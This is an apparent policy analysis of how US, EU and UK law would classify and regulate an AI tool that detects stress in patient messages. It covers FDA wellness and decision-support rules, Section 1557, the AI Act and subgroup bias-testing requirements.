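The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease or other condition. Only a subset of health AI is regulated by the FDA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). A stress detector could fall outside FDA regulation as a wellness product or as clinical decision support.

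Software that encourages a healthy lifestyle isn't a medical device if it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), which is nonbinding guidance, counts stress management as a wellness purpose. A product loses this status if it refers to specific clinical conditions, claims to screen for a disease or prompts specific clinical action. An app that tells its user "you seem stressed, try a breathing exercise" would probably qualify, but the same model sold as a screening test for anxiety disorders would not.

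The message app is harder to classify. FDA gives a food diary that alerts a healthcare provider to unhealthy eating as an example of a wellness product, so alerting a clinician doesn't automatically make software a device. But a flag meant to make a nurse assess a patient looks more like a prompt for clinical action. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* notes that the guidance doesn't specifically address AI products. The guidance also warns that wellness status doesn't establish that a product is safe or effective.

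The other route is in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on January 29. Software for health professionals isn't a device if it meets all four conditions that FDA (2026) takes from the statute:

| Condition | The message app |
|---|---|
| It doesn't analyse medical images or signals | Probably met, because it reads text. A detector that analyses the sound of a voice would probably fail. |
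| It uses medical information about the patient | Probably met, since patients write to the clinic about their care |
| It supports a professional's decision without giving a specific diagnosis or directive | Arguable. A list of follow-up options is safer than a label such as "anxiety disorder". |
| The professional can review the basis for its recommendation | The hardest to meet |

For the last condition, FDA recommends describing the data so that clinicians can judge whether it represents their own patients, including by sex and ethnicity. It also recommends reporting validation results that show any groups in which performance is untested or varies a lot. One of its examples is a tool for following up mammograms, trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites. FDA treats it as a device partly because doctors can't see details such as the ethnicity of the people in the data.

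A nurse can read the message that the app flagged, but may not be able to tell why a BERT-based model scored it 0.7. The nurse also needs time to think. The FDA says software for urgent decisions fails this condition, because people under time pressure tend to rely on its output. A crisis detector like the one at Cerebral, where specialists responded within minutes, would therefore probably count as a medical device.

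Developers can thus use subgroup information to help keep a product outside device regulation. The guidance doesn't require good results, and a developer might satisfy this part by stating that nobody has tested the app on Black patients. Even this disclosure is only recommended, because FDA also accepts other ways of letting clinicians review a recommendation.

If the app gave its advice to patients instead of to the nurse, it couldn't use the decision support exemption, though it might still count as a wellness product.

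### What FDA asks of mental health devices

If the app is a device, the most detailed advice on testing is in FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. According to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, the draft mentions sensitivity, specificity, predictive values and AUC, along with subgroup analysis to check for bias. MedTech Dive reported that FDA still planned to finalize the draft, but FDA put it on the lower-priority "B-list" of its guidance agenda. Even final guidance wouldn't be binding, although FDA can ask for subgroup results when it reviews a particular device.

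FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records a meeting on November 6, 2025, where FDA also asked outside experts about mental health devices that use generative AI. By then the agency had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices, but none that used generative AI for mental health. It asked about chatbot therapy for depression, first on prescription and then over the counter, and about whether a chatbot could diagnose people without a clinician.

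The committee wanted trials that exclude as few people as possible and compare a product with something better than a waiting list. Members also wanted to know how often a product misses signs of danger, and whether it improves people's daily functioning as well as their PHQ-9 scores. They wanted testing to begin under a clinician's supervision. They worried about bias at scale and about patients who lack digital access or have trouble with the language. They warned that products that diagnose and treat several conditions without a clinician might leave underserved people with a bot while others get a human.

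Much of this advice would apply to a stress detector, but it is about riskier products. The summary doesn't specify how many patients a developer should test in each subgroup or how large a gap is acceptable.

### Section 1557 and discrimination by software

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits clinics that receive federal health funding from discriminating based on race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability, whether or not FDA regulates their software. A 2024 rule applies this prohibition to "patient care decision support tools". Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* explains that the term covers even paper flowcharts for triage, so it should cover the message app. McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* notes that the term excludes tools unrelated to clinical decisions,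 such as scheduling tools.

The rule, as reproduced in AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, prohibits a clinic from discriminating through its tools. The clinic must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, sex or another protected trait, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from the tools it identifies.

The duty to look for risky tools has a serious gap. On a literal reading, a clinic wouldn't have to identify the message app, because its only input is text, even if the app missed most stressed Black patients. The duty might not have covered the cost-based program that Obermeyer's team studied either, because that program didn't use race as an input, yet it is one of the best-documented cases of racial bias in health software. The general ban on discrimination would still apply.

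The HHS Office for Civil Rights, which enforces the rule, seems to interpret the duty more broadly in its letter *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025). Its examples include the pulse oximeter, which overestimates blood oxygen in patients of color without taking race as an input. The letter suggests auditing tools in real use, training staff to override them and telling patients about risky ones. But it doesn't require any particular step, and the office expects more of a large hospital than of a small practice.

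In October 2025 a federal court struck down the parts of the rule that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), the government can't enforce those provisions, but the rest of the rule remains in force. The list of void provisions doesn't include the sections on decision support tools and sexual orientation. The duties to identify and reduce risk took effect on May 1, 2025, and the online federal code, eCFR's *Title 45*, still listed them in July 2026.

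How the government will enforce them is less certain. The letter came from the previous administration, and the American College of Radiology reported before the 2025 deadline that changing priorities and a reorganisation had made enforcement harder to predict. On July 23, 2026, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ended liability for unintentional racial disparities under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. Its announcement doesn't mention Section 1557, but that section's ban on racial discrimination comes from Title VI, so it is unclear whether HHS would act against a clinic whose detector unintentionally missed more Black patients. HHS says it will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination.

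### State laws

State rules can be stricter. Covington's *FDA to Convene Advisory Committee Meeting on GenAI Mental Health Devices* (2025) names Illinois among the states paying attention to AI in mental health. Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act of August 2025 forbids therapists to use AI to detect emotions or mental states, or to let it make therapeutic decisions by itself. A therapy practice there probably couldn't use the message app, however well it worked. The Act's definition of a licensed professional appears to leave out physicians, so a family doctor's clinic might be able to use it.

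Nevada restricts how mental health providers use AI in direct care but allows it for administrative work. Utah requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and limits what their makers do with users' data. None of these three laws requires testing accuracy in subgroups.

### The European Union

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, as in the US, the app's classification depends on its intended purpose. Software for general wellbeing isn't a medical device. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before sale. If the developer says the app finds patients who may need treatment, it will probably be in class IIa.

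That classification also brings in the AI Act, which treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs independent assessment. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems come closer to compulsory subgroup testing than anything in US law:

- Training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people the system is for, and suit the place where clinics will use it.
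- The developer must examine the data for biases that could harm health or lead to discrimination, and take steps to reduce them.
- The technical documentation must give accuracy for specific groups of people on whom the system is meant to be used. Where appropriate, the instructions for users must do so too.

The Act doesn't specify which groups or how many people to include, or how large a gap is too large. Its duties don't yet apply to the app. Under the 2024 text, they apply to medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying that date to as late as August 2, 2028, and a month later it proposed removing medical devices from the Act's direct requirements. For now, the device rules require clinical evidence for the intended patients and monitoring after sale, but they don't specifically require results by race or sexual orientation.

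A wellbeing version of the app could still be high-risk if a public clinic used its scores to decide who is eligible for care. The rules for that category were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the Commission proposed delaying them to December 2, 2027.

The Act has separate rules for emotion recognition, but these probably don't cover the app because they apply to systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. Under the Commission's guidelines of February 2025, inferring emotions from written text doesn't count, but inferring them from how someone types does. Since February 2025 the Act has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer who uses software to detect stress in employees' voices may therefore break the ban. The ban doesn't cover detecting stress in their emails, although data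 protection and employment law may still prevent it.

### The United Kingdom

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published guidance on digital mental health technology in February 2025. Under this guidance, a product counts as a medical device if it has a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or monitoring a mental health condition, and its software does enough to qualify. An app that only displays fixed advice doesn't do enough. The message app processes each patient's words, so its status would depend mainly on its purpose.

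Great Britain still uses older classification rules than the EU. Much software falls into class I under these older rules, and its maker certifies it without an independent assessment. The MHRA has planned to move more software into higher classes. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has an evidence standards framework for digital health products, which it extended to AI in 2022. In it, NICE asks companies to show how they have considered health inequalities and reduced bias, and to provide stronger evidence when a product influences diagnosis or treatment. The framework is voluntary, but an NHS buyer can require companies to meet it.

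Equality law may matter more. The Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by using facial recognition without trying to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court didn't prescribe a particular test. An NHS clinic that bought the message app without asking how accurate it was for minority patients would be in a similar position.

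### Using race in a decision

Measuring a detector's accuracy by race is legally much safer than treating patients differently because of race. Using a lower threshold for Black patients might find more of those who are stressed, but two patients with the same score would then get different responses because of their race. In the US, this could count as intentional discrimination under Title VI, whatever the clinic's motive. In its July 2026 announcement, HHS criticised race-based decisions made to reduce the risk of enforcement.

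Recalibrating scores by race carries some of the same risk. The civil rights office's letter discusses a kidney function formula that gave different results for patients recorded as Black, which led to fewer referrals to specialists. According to the letter, clinics that use the formula must make reasonable efforts to ensure that Black patients don't lose services. An adjustment that helps minority patients is easier to defend on medical grounds, but adding race as an input would clearly make the tool subject to the duty to identify and reduce risk. A developer could avoid that duty by leaving race out, even where this makes the scores less accurate for a minority.

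EU data protection law generally forbids processing data on ethnicity, health or sexual orientation without a specific justification such as explicit consent. The AI Act will let developers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias when nothing else would work, under strict safeguards. UK law rarely allows a service to treat someone worse because of race, but it allows proportionate steps to help a disadvantaged group. In all three systems, a lower threshold for patients without a regular doctor would be easier to justify than one based on race.

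### Which subgroup tests are compulsory

The table covers a US version that counts as decision support in a federally funded clinic, an EU version that is a class IIa device, and a UK version for an NHS clinic.

| Check | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe who is in the training data | Recommended | Compulsory from August 2027 at the earliest | Recommended |
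| Report accuracy for relevant groups | Recommended | Compulsory from August 2027 at the earliest | Recommended |
| Look for possible discrimination | Compulsory if a protected trait is an input | Compulsory from August 2027 at the earliest | Compulsory for the clinic, by a method it chooses |
| Monitor results by group in real use | Recommended | Monitoring is compulsory, but not by group | Recommended |
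| Test a set number of stressed patients in each group | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Test combinations such as Hispanic women | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Keep the gap in sensitivity below a limit | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Compare who gets help after a flag | Not required | Not required | Not required |

If the EU adopts the Commission's proposals in full, the August 2027 duties could start later or not apply directly to the app.

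### Whether the rules should be stricter

Supporters of stricter rules object that a developer can avoid review by changing what it claims about a product. At the FDA committee's public hearing, Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research called the line between wellness tools and mental health devices flawed, because people can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association described products that companies market as one thing and people use as another. A stress detector is especially likely to fall between wellness tool and mental health device because stress isn't a diagnosis, but in writing it looks much like anxiety and depression. Patients also can't protect themselves when a detector fails to flag them and they don't know it.

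Developers reply that slow and costly review keeps useful products from patients. The head of Kintsugi, which screens people's voices for depression and anxiety, told the committee that long regulatory cycles and unclear payment are hard on start-ups. Another founder asked for lower fees and simpler evidence requirements for small firms. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes similar criticism of FDA's earlier limits on decision support software, including from the chairman of the Senate health committee.

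Subgroup testing would add to these costs. If a rule required developers to measure sensitivity to within 5 points in each of five minority groups, and 10% of each group were stressed, a developer would need questionnaires from about 12,300 people. A large company could manage that, but a community clinic building a tool for its own patients probably couldn't. Some developers might drop their medical claims and sell the same model as a wellness product.

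A strict limit on gaps between groups could also block detectors that help minority patients. The detector in the invented clinic widened the gap but still got help to more minority patients, as long as ordinary care continued. A regulator that banned it until the gap closed would take that help away. No study has yet shown that a stress detector improves minority patients' health, so the benefit they would lose under stricter rules is hypothetical. The harm those rules would prevent is also hypothetical.

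Of the possible new rules, compulsory disclosure has the strongest case. Developers would have to publish how many stressed people they tested in each group and how many of those the detector identified, even if they tested none. This would cost far less than a large trial in every group, and clinics could see which patients a product might fail. The rule should also cover wellness products that clinics use, or developers could avoid it by marketing their detectors as wellness products.

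US policy has been moving the other way. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that developers of certified health record software must provide details of the predictive AI they supply with it, in what officials call a "model card". ASTP/ONC, the federal office that runs the certification program, proposes removing these requirements in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* to reduce costs for developers and providers. The office still listed this as a proposal in August 2026.
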